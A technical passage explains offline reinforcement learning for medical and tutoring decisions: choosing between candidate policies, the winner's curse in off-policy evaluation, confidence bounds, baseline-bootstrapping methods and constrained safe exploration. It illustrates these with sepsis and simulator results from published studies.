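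*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, February 2026) argues for more pessimism. Its method, Geo-IQL, measures how far each recorded state and action lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The 30% closest to their neighbours receive no penalty, and the rest lose more reward the more isolated they are. Ordinary IQL then learns from the adjusted rewards. The penalties are calculated once, before training, so they add almost nothing to the training time. On records from a hopping robot, the average score rose from 80.1 to 98.9 and varied much less between training runs. On two other robots, the scores hardly changed.

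The theoretical argument for Geo-IQL requires that a small change in the state or dose never changes the true value abruptly, and that the penalty grows faster with distance than the value can change. Nobody knows how fast the value can change for patients, and some drugs have a sharp threshold between a helpful and a toxic dose.

Wanjari also compared IQL and Geo-IQL on sepsis records, with the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors:

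| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Policy's Q-value minus that of the clinicians' action | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Average difference from clinicians' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |

Wanjari concludes that Geo-IQL improves on clinicians, whereas IQL only imitates them. But none of these measures estimates survival. Each algorithm's Q-values came from its own Q-function, and the two functions were trained on different rewards, so the positive figure shows only that Geo-IQL's Q-function assigns high values to Geo-IQL's choices. Agreement with clinicians in the last few steps is also ambiguous, because it includes patients who died. For them, a policy that matches the clinicians may be responding to a crisis, or copying treatment that failed or that doctors were already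 withdrawing.

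## Choosing between candidate policies without trying them

An analyst who runs three algorithms on the same records, each with four penalty sizes and five random seeds, ends up with 60 policies. The hospital can use only one, and must choose it without trying any of them on patients. The penalty size is a hyperparameter, a setting the analyst fixes before training. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a comparison across 114 datasets, warns that the way researchers select hyperparameters can change which algorithm appears best. Healthcare has no standard method for selecting them, according to *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*.

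### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 20 policies would each lead to 70% survival, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 5 percentage points, about what 84 effective patients would give. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The highest of the 20 will average 79.3%, although no policy is better than any other. The exaggeration, often called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates:

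| Candidates | Average exaggeration, standard error of 5 points | With four times as many patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Estimates from the same patients usually share some of their error, which raises or lowers all the candidates' estimates together. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the exaggeration would be about 30% smaller.

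Noise can also lead to choosing the wrong policy. If one of the 20 policies had a true survival rate of 75%, it would have the highest estimate only about 23% of the time. With four times as many patients, this would rise to about 56%.

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, express both problems in one line. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the selected policy, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the best candidate and the estimator is unbiased, then

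$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi})\right] \;\ge\; J(\pi^{\dagger}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat{\pi})\right]$$

When the candidate with the highest estimate is selected, that estimate is on average at least as high as the best candidate's true value, and the selected candidate's true value can be no higher than that. Saito and Nomura tried 1,000 settings on a simulated problem with a single decision, using 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for selection. When the policy that produced the records was already good, the selected policy was significantly worse but was estimated to be substantially better. A search algorithm that concentrated on promising settings did no better than random search, and sometimes worse, because it found more settings with inflated estimates. To address this, Saito and Nomura propose scoring candidates conservatively and favouring those that imitate the recorded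 decisions.

An analyst can also use statistical methods to correct the estimate of the winner's value. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for how the winner was selected. But according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, common corrections increase the variance, sometimes so much that nobody can tell whether the winner is worth using. The simpler solution is to evaluate the winner on records from people whose data were not used to choose it.

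### A selection procedure

1. Before looking at any results, write down the candidates, the estimator that will rank them, and the minimum coverage and effective sample size that a policy must have.
2. Split the records by person into training, ranking and test sets. If a patient has two hospital stays, both go into the same set. Where possible, take the test set from a later period or another hospital, since the policy will have to work there too.
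3. Train every candidate on the training set.
4. Estimate each candidate's value on the ranking set, discard those that fail the minimum checks, and pick the highest.
5. Estimate the winner's value once on the test set. If the result is disappointing and the analyst goes back for the runner-up, the test set has become a second ranking set.
6. On the same test set, estimate the value of current practice and of simple rules, such as a guideline threshold, a cloned policy or the most common action in each state.

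The last step can keep a hospital from adopting a complicated policy that does no better than a one-line rule, and it also tests the estimator. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* compared several policies on 500 held-out patients, including one that chose treatments at random. The random policy's estimated value was negative under the doubly robust estimator but positive under FQE. Only one of the main policies beat the clinicians under both estimators, by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300) under the doubly robust one. That result is still weak evidence, because the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from clinicians' estimated behavior.

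That interval is for a paired difference, which compares two policies on the same patients so that some of the shared noise cancels. If two estimates each have a standard error of 5 points and a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points. With estimates from separate groups of patients, the standard error would be about 7.1 points.

Setting aside a test set leaves fewer patients for evaluating a policy, which makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 of a hospital's 4,000 patients go into the test set and the effective sample size is 5% of that, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 50 patients. At 70% survival, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of 5 points.

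The procedure also picks one policy for everyone. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) instead selects a policy for each new person.

### When separate data do not remove the exaggeration

Splitting the records works well for importance sampling with known action probabilities. It can fail when the final estimate comes from a fitted model, because models trained on separate groups of people can be wrong in the same way.

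In the earlier tutoring example, no sound student had received a worked example. A simple regression predicted that a sound student would score 52 after a worked example, but the true score was 36, compared with 42 after a problem. If the analyst splits the records in half, neither half contains a sound student who received a worked example, so the regressions fitted to each half both predict about 52. The policy chooses worked examples based on the first regression, and the second estimates that students would gain 10 points when they would actually lose 6.

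Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this kind of exaggeration can be arbitrarily large even with randomised data, accurate predictions and separate samples. They also simulated a refugee programme in which no way of assigning people to cities could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Standard evaluation with a fitted model still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes, made in the same way, range from 22% to 75%. Some of those gains may be real, and one of the original teams has since established an improvement using an evaluation without a fitted model. But Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in one leading management journal, and 53 of them relied on fitted models.

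A flaw in data preparation, such as the one caused by the time bins in the simulated insulin trial, also affects every part of the split. Frost and colleagues found that 45 of 50 healthcare studies evaluated policies only on past records, where such a flaw can go unnoticed.

### Ranking 96 sepsis policies

An estimator can overestimate every policy's value and still rank the policies correctly. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested how well different estimators rank policies, using a sepsis simulator in which they could calculate every policy's true value. The set-up resembled that of the OPERA tests, with returns from −1 for death to 1 for survival.

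The team trained 96 policies by varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the number of training rounds. Training and ranking each used 10,000 simulated patients, and the team repeated the experiment ten times. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relationship:

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | 1,920 |
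| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | 1 |
| Simulation in a fitted model | 0.66 | 2 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | 1,921 |

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) ranked the policies best but needed by far the most computing, because it fits a new regression for each policy in each of 20 rounds. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the clinicians' behavior, regardless of the number of candidates. Its estimates for good policies ranged over almost the whole scale, but it still separated good policies from bad ones fairly well. The Q-values from training required no extra computation but were nearly useless for ranking, with a correlation below 0.3.

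Tang and Wiens combined the two best methods, using weighted importance sampling to pick the 24 most promising policies and FQE to rank them. This cut the number of FQE regressions from 1,920 to 480. The combined method matched or beat FQE alone on regret, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the chosen one. With only 500 patients for ranking, however, the first stage became less reliable and sometimes discarded good policies.

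All four estimators almost always ranked a policy nearly as good as the best one in their top five, even when the policy they ranked first was poor. Offline ranking may therefore be more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for picking a single policy.

The simulation was an easier test than real hospital data. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the records covered every action well, and there were no missing measurements or hidden confounders. Regret rose slightly when the records came from a near-optimal policy that rarely tried other actions. The candidate policies were also trained with ordinary Q-learning, without pessimism.

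### Choosing the evaluator's settings

FQE has its own hyperparameters, which an analyst must set before using it to choose a policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, found that FQE often diverges when it evaluates policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a method many healthcare studies use. However, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that value estimates were least inflated for cloned policies and most inflated for policies trained without any constraint to stay near the records. Keeping the candidates close to current practice therefore makes their estimates easier to trust.

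The obvious way to choose between two fitted Q-functions is to see which one better predicts the reward plus the next state's value on held-out records. This can favour the wrong one. Suppose a treatment leads with equal probability to a state worth 80 or a state worth 20, and the patient then receives exactly that reward. A second Q-function understates the difference between the two states:

| | Value of the treatment | Values of the next states | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Average |
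|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Q-function | 50 | 80 and 20 | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong Q-function | 50 | 65 and 35 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

The correct Q-function has twice the error because its values reflect how much the patients' prospects differ, and nobody can predict which state a patient will reach. More data would not change the result.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squaring the errors. They multiply each error by the difference between the two candidates' predictions and then average, so unpredictable errors cancel. In the example, the correct Q-function scores 0 and the wrong one 112.5. The full method compares every pair of candidates and subtracts a penalty that allows for the possibility that none is exactly right. It performed well on simulated robots, but van der Laan and colleagues did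 not test it on patients or students.

### Splitting the records many times

With few records, the result can depend on which students are assigned to which set. Suppose that only 3 of 200 students received a sequence of exercises that works especially well. If the analyst splits the students in half at random, there is about a 25% chance that all three end up in the same half. Then either the algorithm has no examples of the sequence to learn from, or the ranking set has no evidence that it works. With an 80/20 split, the chance rises to about 52%.

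Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, prove that a single split can fail badly in such cases, whereas the average over enough splits identifies the best algorithm. Their method selects a recipe, meaning an algorithm and its hyperparameters, instead of a finished policy:

1. Split the records in half at random.
2. Train a policy with each recipe on one half and estimate its value on the other.
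3. Repeat with new random splits, usually five in total.
4. Choose the recipe with the highest average estimate.
5. Retrain it on all the records.

In the example with three students, the chance that all five splits fail is about 0.1%. Retraining then uses the data that each split had set aside, which matters most when there are only a few hundred records.

The team compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into five parts and uses each in turn for ranking. The numbers are the true returns of the retrained policies, so they are comparable only within a row:

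| Simulated task | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis with a partly hidden state, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Maths tutor, 200 students | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot arms moving an object | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Cross-validation did worse partly because each ranking set held only a fifth of the records, which left few matching trajectories for weighted importance sampling. The advantage of repeated splitting shrank as the data grew, but it remained at 5,000 patients in the sepsis task.

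The tutor simulator drew on a study of about 200 primary-school pupils learning about volume. The improvement in this simulator was small, and even the best candidate was only slightly better than the policy chosen by cross-validation. In the larger sepsis task, the team chose among as many as 540 recipes, which left far more room for a bad choice.

Repeated splitting improves the choice of policy but does not give a trustworthy estimate of the final policy's value. The winning average tends to be too high because it was selected as the highest of many, and retraining on all the records leaves none for testing the final policy. An analyst who needs a trustworthy estimate has to set aside a test set before the first split and keep it out of the retraining, so the policy learns from less data.

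### How much data selection needs

In the worst case, choosing the better of two policies is no easier than measuring the value of either. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* by showing how to turn any selection method into an evaluation method. Suppose the target policy's value lies between 0 and 100 points. The method first chooses between the policy and a fixed payment of 50 points. If it picks the policy, the policy is worth more than 50, so the next payment offered is 75. Seven such choices, each halving the remaining range, locate the value to within a point. A method that could always select correctly from a small dataset could therefore evaluate any policy from a similarly small one.

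Without further assumptions, the number of trajectories needed to select a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the usual 25 sepsis treatments and five decisions, $A^{H-1}$ is already 390,625. In contrast, adding more candidates costs little, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number.

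Selection needs less data in some cases. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even if their value is hard to estimate. FQE can also select efficiently if the records cover every candidate's states and actions and the regression can represent their Q-functions.

Another option is to choose the Q-function that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. This can take less data than FQE, and the analyst can tune it by ordinary validation. But the records must also cover an optimal policy, and one of the candidates must have a nearly correct Q-function. A Q-function that is exactly 100 times too large everywhere still leads to the best choices, but this method would rank it below a less distorted Q-function with a worse policy. Analysts usually cannot verify from the records that a nearly correct candidate exists.

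Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on simple control problems. Picking ten policies with FQE and then choosing among them with the Bellman equation worked consistently well, and better than either method alone. They then tried each method on two Atari games, with a million recorded steps split evenly between training the candidates and selecting among them, but neither consistently beat picking a policy at random. A hospital with far fewer records and narrower coverage has little reason to prefer the top-ranked policy to a close competitor that departs less from current practice.

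## Guaranteeing that a new policy is no worse than current practice

The top-ranked candidate may still be worse than what doctors or teachers already do. High-confidence off-policy evaluation addresses this by replacing the estimate of a policy's value with a lower confidence bound, a number that is rarely above the true value. Thomas builds a procedure for safe policy improvement on such bounds:

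1. Split the trajectories into two sets.
2. Use the first set to find one candidate policy, by any method.
3. Use the second set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value, with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is above the value of current practice, known as the baseline. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the current policy.

"No solution found" means only that the records were not enough to establish an improvement. A better policy may still exist, and it may even be the rejected candidate.

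The procedure allows only one attempt. If an analyst independently tests ten policies that are worse than current practice, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. Dividing $\delta$ by ten brings that chance back to at most 5%, but requires about 77% more data with the simplest bound.

If researchers computed a 95% lower bound on a policy's value from each of many new datasets, the bound would be too high in at most 5% of them. Thomas also warns that people often misread a bound of 0.8 as a 95% probability that the policy's value is at least 0.8, but the value is a fixed number that is either at least 0.8 or not.

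### What a guarantee costs in data

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If no return is negative and no weighted return can exceed $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the baseline's value is known, and the new policy's estimate is 0.05 higher. The policy passes if the subtracted term is below 0.05, which requires

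$$n > \frac{b^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2 \times 0.05^2}$$

At 95% confidence, this is about $600\,b^2$:

| Source of the trajectories | Largest weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| The new policy itself, as in one arm of a trial | 1 | 600 |
| Another policy, few decisions | 10 | 60,000 |
| Another policy, more decisions | 110 | 7.2 million |

In the earlier example of a tutor that chose exercises by coin flip, the target policy multiplied a student's weight by up to 1.6 at each exercise. The largest possible weight therefore grows quickly, to about 10 after five exercises and 110 after ten.

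Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes 54% more data, while halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as much. If the hospital has to estimate the baseline from the same records, and splits the 5% risk evenly between the two estimates, the data requirement rises from 60,000 to about 89,000. Even these figures are optimistic, because a policy that is truly 0.05 better will have an estimated lead of at least 0.05 only about half the time.

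### Tighter bounds and approximate ones

Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest possible weighted return, which may never occur in the data. The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The largest possible value $b$ now matters much less as records accumulate, because the term that contains it shrinks with $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. If weighted returns can reach 10 but have a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.05 lead requires:

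| Method | Error rate | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | At most 5% | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | At most 5% | 5,900 |
| Student's t-test | About 5% | 1,100 |

Thomas developed another exact bound, which replaces every weighted return above a cap with the cap. This cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original average. The analyst chooses the cap using a fifth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, because using the same data for both would invalidate the proof. In Thomas's experiments, this was almost always the tightest of the exact bounds.

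One of those experiments used a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose between two groups of advertisements over ten visits. The current policy earned 4.32 clicks per thousand visits and the new one 4.96. With 100,000 visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 4.47, enough to approve it. The vasopressin study had about 1/28 as many people for learning its rule.

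Approximate methods need less data because they rely on stronger assumptions. The t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few trajectories have most of the total weight. The bootstrap resamples the trajectories, typically 2,000 times, recomputes the estimate each time, and takes a low percentile of the results. The version Thomas recommends also corrects for bias and skew. This bootstrap works with weighted importance sampling, which the exact bounds cannot use, and the combination gave the tightest bounds.

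However, the bootstrap's 5% error rate is only approximate. In Thomas's tests, the rate rose well above 5% when there were few trajectories and the new policy was worse than the old one. In that case, weighted importance sampling gives an estimate close to the old policy's value, so the bound is too high for the new policy. Thomas considers this tolerable because the bound still tends to fall below the old policy's value, so the new policy fails the test. That defence does not work if a hospital sets its threshold below current practice, for example because it would accept slightly worse outcomes from a much cheaper treatment.

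Radi (2022), in *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning*, used the bootstrap to decide when a policy was ready to replace the one that produced the records. In a simulated driving task with 200 trajectories for evaluation, most error rates were within the 5% target and two slightly exceeded it. Bounds based on a fitted model or a weighted doubly robust estimate detected that the learned policy had become better than the old one, but bounds based on weighted importance sampling did not. The bootstrap does not account for a fitted model's bias, so a hospital cannot assume the same error rate for its patients.

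### Copying current practice where records are thin

The methods so far test a finished policy. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) instead restricts which policies the algorithm can learn. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling.) Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use a simple count rule:

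$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } n(s,a) < n_{\min}$$

Where an action has too few records in a state, the new policy chooses it exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest Q-value. The table adapts an example from Laroche and colleagues to 100 similar patients, with a minimum of 25 cases:

| Treatment | Cases | Estimated return | Baseline | Highest estimate | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
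|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 30 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average estimated return | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

SPIBB moves patients from treatment B to treatment C, both of which have enough cases, and leaves the use of A and D unchanged. The looser version can reduce the use of a rare treatment but never increase it. This version has no proof of safety, though it did better than the strict version in most of the team's experiments.

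Suppose the analyst instead applies a pessimistic penalty to the same data, subtracting $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ from each estimate. The policy then gives everyone D until $\kappa$ reaches about 24, then C until about 41, and then B, the most common treatment. The choice of treatment depends heavily on $\kappa$, and every patient always gets the same one. SPIBB keeps D at its current rate, so if D really is the best treatment, patients keep the benefit they already get from it.

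Laroche and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small grid maze, repeating each test 100,000 times with new data. A penalty of 0.003 worked very well on average, but one of 0.002 or less had almost no effect, and with 0.004 or more the agent ignored the goal and stayed where data were plentiful. Even at 0.003, some small datasets led to disastrous policies. The looser version of SPIBB beat the baseline even when averaged over the worst 1% of runs. But when the baseline was poor, the penalty did better on small datasets, because SPIBB kept copying the baseline's bad decisions.

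### How much the SPIBB guarantee is worth

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the strict version satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\mu) - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\min}}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the value in a model fitted to the records, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is never negative, so the last term limits the loss. SPIBB's guarantee compares the learned policy with current practice, which produced the records, while Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism compares it with the best possible policy.

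The limit is very loose. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated it in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* for a simulated boat that has to stay near a waterfall without going over. The problem has only 25 states and 5 actions, returns run from 0 to 80, and the baseline scores about 30. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 8 points at 95% confidence would require about two million records of an action in a state before the policy could change how often it chose that action there. A threshold of 7 records performed best in their experiments, but the formula then permits a loss of over 4,000 points. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at such thresholds, and the evidence that SPIBB is safe there comes from its good experimental results.

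Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cutoff with a budget for departures from the baseline:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\right| \le \epsilon$$

The uncertainty $e(s,a)$ shrinks as records accumulate, so well-recorded actions use less of the budget. Scholl and colleagues showed that this method is not provably safe, contrary to the claim by Nadjahi and colleagues. The original proof assumes that uncertainty about the next step is at most slightly greater than uncertainty about the current one. If 100 patients in one state split evenly between two next states, each next state has 50 records and $\sqrt{2}$ times the uncertainty. That violates the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71, and most healthcare studies use about 0.99.

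Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to choose actions that, on average, did at least as well as the baseline's, judging by the recorded returns. With a million recorded steps, the repaired version averaged 35.4 in the worst 1% of runs, compared with 29.5 for the baseline, but the guaranteed minimum was only 21.5. With 10,000 steps, the repaired version was almost indistinguishable from the baseline.

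All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which hospitals do not record. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proved that SPIBB can still have a guarantee when the analyst estimates the baseline from the data, and found little loss of performance in experiments.

### Stating what must not happen

A policy can improve a combined score, such as the logic tutor's reward for test scores and speed, while making one part of it worse. Seldonian algorithms let the user list outcomes that must not occur and the probability of failure they will accept. The algorithm must either meet every condition or return "no solution found".

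Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply this to several rewards at once. The user gives each reward a weight $\lambda_k$, and the algorithm maximises the weighted total subject to

$$\Pr\left(J_k(\pi) \ge J_k(\mu) - \zeta \ \text{ for every reward } k\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\zeta$ is a small permitted loss. A badly chosen weight can therefore make the policy less useful, but should not make it much worse than the baseline on any one reward. In each state, the algorithm applies the soft budget and also requires that the new choices be at least as good as the baseline's for each reward, according to a fitted model.

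They also tested a version of Thomas's approach that computes a separate lower bound for each of the $d$ rewards, each with a failure probability of $\delta/d$. With Hoeffding's inequality, going from one bound to two takes only about 23% more data. On 100 random grid mazes with a goal and pits to avoid, suitably tuned versions of both methods kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%. Maximising the weighted total of the rewards often failed, regardless of the amount of data.

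Satija and colleagues then used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and used the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points each time the policy chose a treatment with fewer than ten training examples in that state. The doubly robust estimates on held-out patients were:

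| User's priority | Policy | Survival return | Points lost for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted total, no safeguards | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted total, no safeguards | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When the user chose survival as the only objective, the unprotected policy doubled the use of rare treatments, and SPIBB prevented this. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The unprotected policy recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states, with a large dose in 295. The SPIBB policy that weighted both rewards equally recommended a vasopressor in 93, with a large dose in 47.

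A separate reward for rarity also did better than deleting rare treatments from the data. When Satija and colleagues raised the cutoff to 100 examples and deleted everything below it, ordinary reinforcement learning had an estimated survival return of 11.3. Their method reached 86.8 with the separate reward.

The survival estimates are hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, a value of 64.8 corresponds to about 18% of patients dying and 86.8 to about 7%. No known change in fluid and vasopressor doses reduces deaths by nearly that much. Satija and colleagues say that their estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use.

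The formal guarantee is weak here too. It permits a loss of $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10{,}000\,\epsilon$ points with the study's discount factor of 0.99. Limiting the loss to 5 points would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.0005. Even with 1,000 records of each of two treatments in a state, the policy could then switch only about one patient in 4,000 from one to the other. The equal-weights policy changes far more than that. Its results were identical to those of a version without the budget, which suggests that the budget was too loose to have any effect. The theory also has a gap, because the repaired proof by Scholl and colleagues relies on averages of recorded returns, and they know of no way to extend it to estimates from a fitted model like the one used here.

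### What the word "guarantee" leaves out

Even an exact bound is valid only if its assumptions hold.

**The action probabilities must be right**, because small errors in them multiply over a trajectory. If the weights are 22% too large, a policy worth 0.60 appears worth about 0.73, and with enough records the test would approve it over a baseline worth 0.65.

**Trajectories must be independent.** Students in the same class share a teacher, and patients on the same ward share staff. If 600 students come from 24 classes of 25 and the correlation between classmates' results is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 176 independent students. The margin of error is then about 0.09 instead of 0.05.

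**The guarantee requires that there be no unmeasured confounding.** In the earlier example, where nobody recorded the severity of patients' illness, never giving a helpful drug appeared to raise survival by 7.2 points. With about 1,160 such patients, Hoeffding's inequality would give 95% confidence that withholding the drug is better than current practice.

A bound computed on last year's records applies only if the patient population stays the same. Suppose a new policy raises survival by 10 percentage points among mild cases and lowers it by 20 among severe ones. If 20% of patients are severe, the policy raises average survival by 4 points. If a bad winter increases that share to 50%, the policy lowers average survival by 5 points.

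The same example shows that a guarantee about the average does not protect each group. Average survival rises by 4 points in the original population, so the policy could correctly pass the test while harming a fifth of patients. Seldonian methods can address this by setting a separate condition for each group's outcome, and Satija and colleagues note that their method could include fairness objectives. But each group then needs enough records of its own. For five equal groups, a lead of 0.05 in each and weights of up to 10, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 460,000 trajectories, compared with 60,000 for testing only the average. Separate conditions also protect only the groups that someone thought to list and whose members can be identified from the records.

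## Limiting harm while new data are collected

When a safety test returns "no solution found", the hospital keeps its current policy, and its new records have the same gaps as the old ones. Similarly, if a tutor has never given a worked example to a student who understands the material well, teaching another ten thousand students the same way will not produce such a case. A pessimistic policy also leaves these gaps unfilled. Learning the value of an untried action requires trying it, with limits on how much people can lose.

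### A limit on expected cost

The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. If $J_r$ and $J_c$ are a policy's expected total reward and cost, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Suppose a cautious vasopressor policy leads to 60% survival and an average of one hour of abnormal heart rhythm per patient, while a bold policy leads to 70% survival and five hours. If the average must not exceed two hours, the best mixture treats a quarter of patients under the bold policy, and 62.5% of all patients survive.

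Linear programming can find such a solution if the problem is small and its transition probabilities are known, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). For larger problems, analysts usually turn the limit into a price, $\lambda$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this Lagrangian form as

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

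The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost. Compared with the cautious policy, the bold policy adds 10 points of survival and four hours of cost, so the two tie at $\lambda = 2.5$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The agent prefers the bold policy for everyone when $\lambda$ is just under 2.5 and the cautious policy for everyone when it is just over, so the cost can swing between five hours and one. *CSPO* (2026) describes this overshooting and proposes smaller corrections where the cost is very sensitive to the policy.

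When an agent learns while treating real patients, each overshoot of a safety limit means a period of excess harm. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a constrained decision process restricts the agent's final policy, whereas conservative exploration restricts what the agent does while learning.

A limit on average harm can still allow severe harm to a few patients. For example, if the limit is an average of two hours of abnormal heart rhythm per patient, a policy would meet it whether it caused two hours in every patient or 100 hours in two of every 100 patients and none in the rest.

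An alternative, mentioned in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average harm among the worst-affected patients. For the worst-affected 2%, this average is two hours under the first policy and 100 under the second. It is hard to estimate because a sample of 1,000 patients includes only 20 in that group. One algorithm works around the small sample by assuming that harm follows a normal distribution, but *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when extreme harm is common. In the example, it would give about 36 hours for the second policy instead of 100.

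### Excluding actions outright

Some actions should be forbidden regardless of any benefit elsewhere. If a patient is allergic to a drug, better results for other patients do not justify giving it. An action mask removes such options before the agent chooses, so their probability is zero. A shield checks the action the agent proposes and replaces it if it breaks a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats both as ways to enforce safety alongside limits on expected cost.

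Zhao warns against writing a hard exclusion only as a large negative reward, because a high enough estimated value can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 50 points, a forbidden drug can still rank first if the agent overestimates its value by 60.

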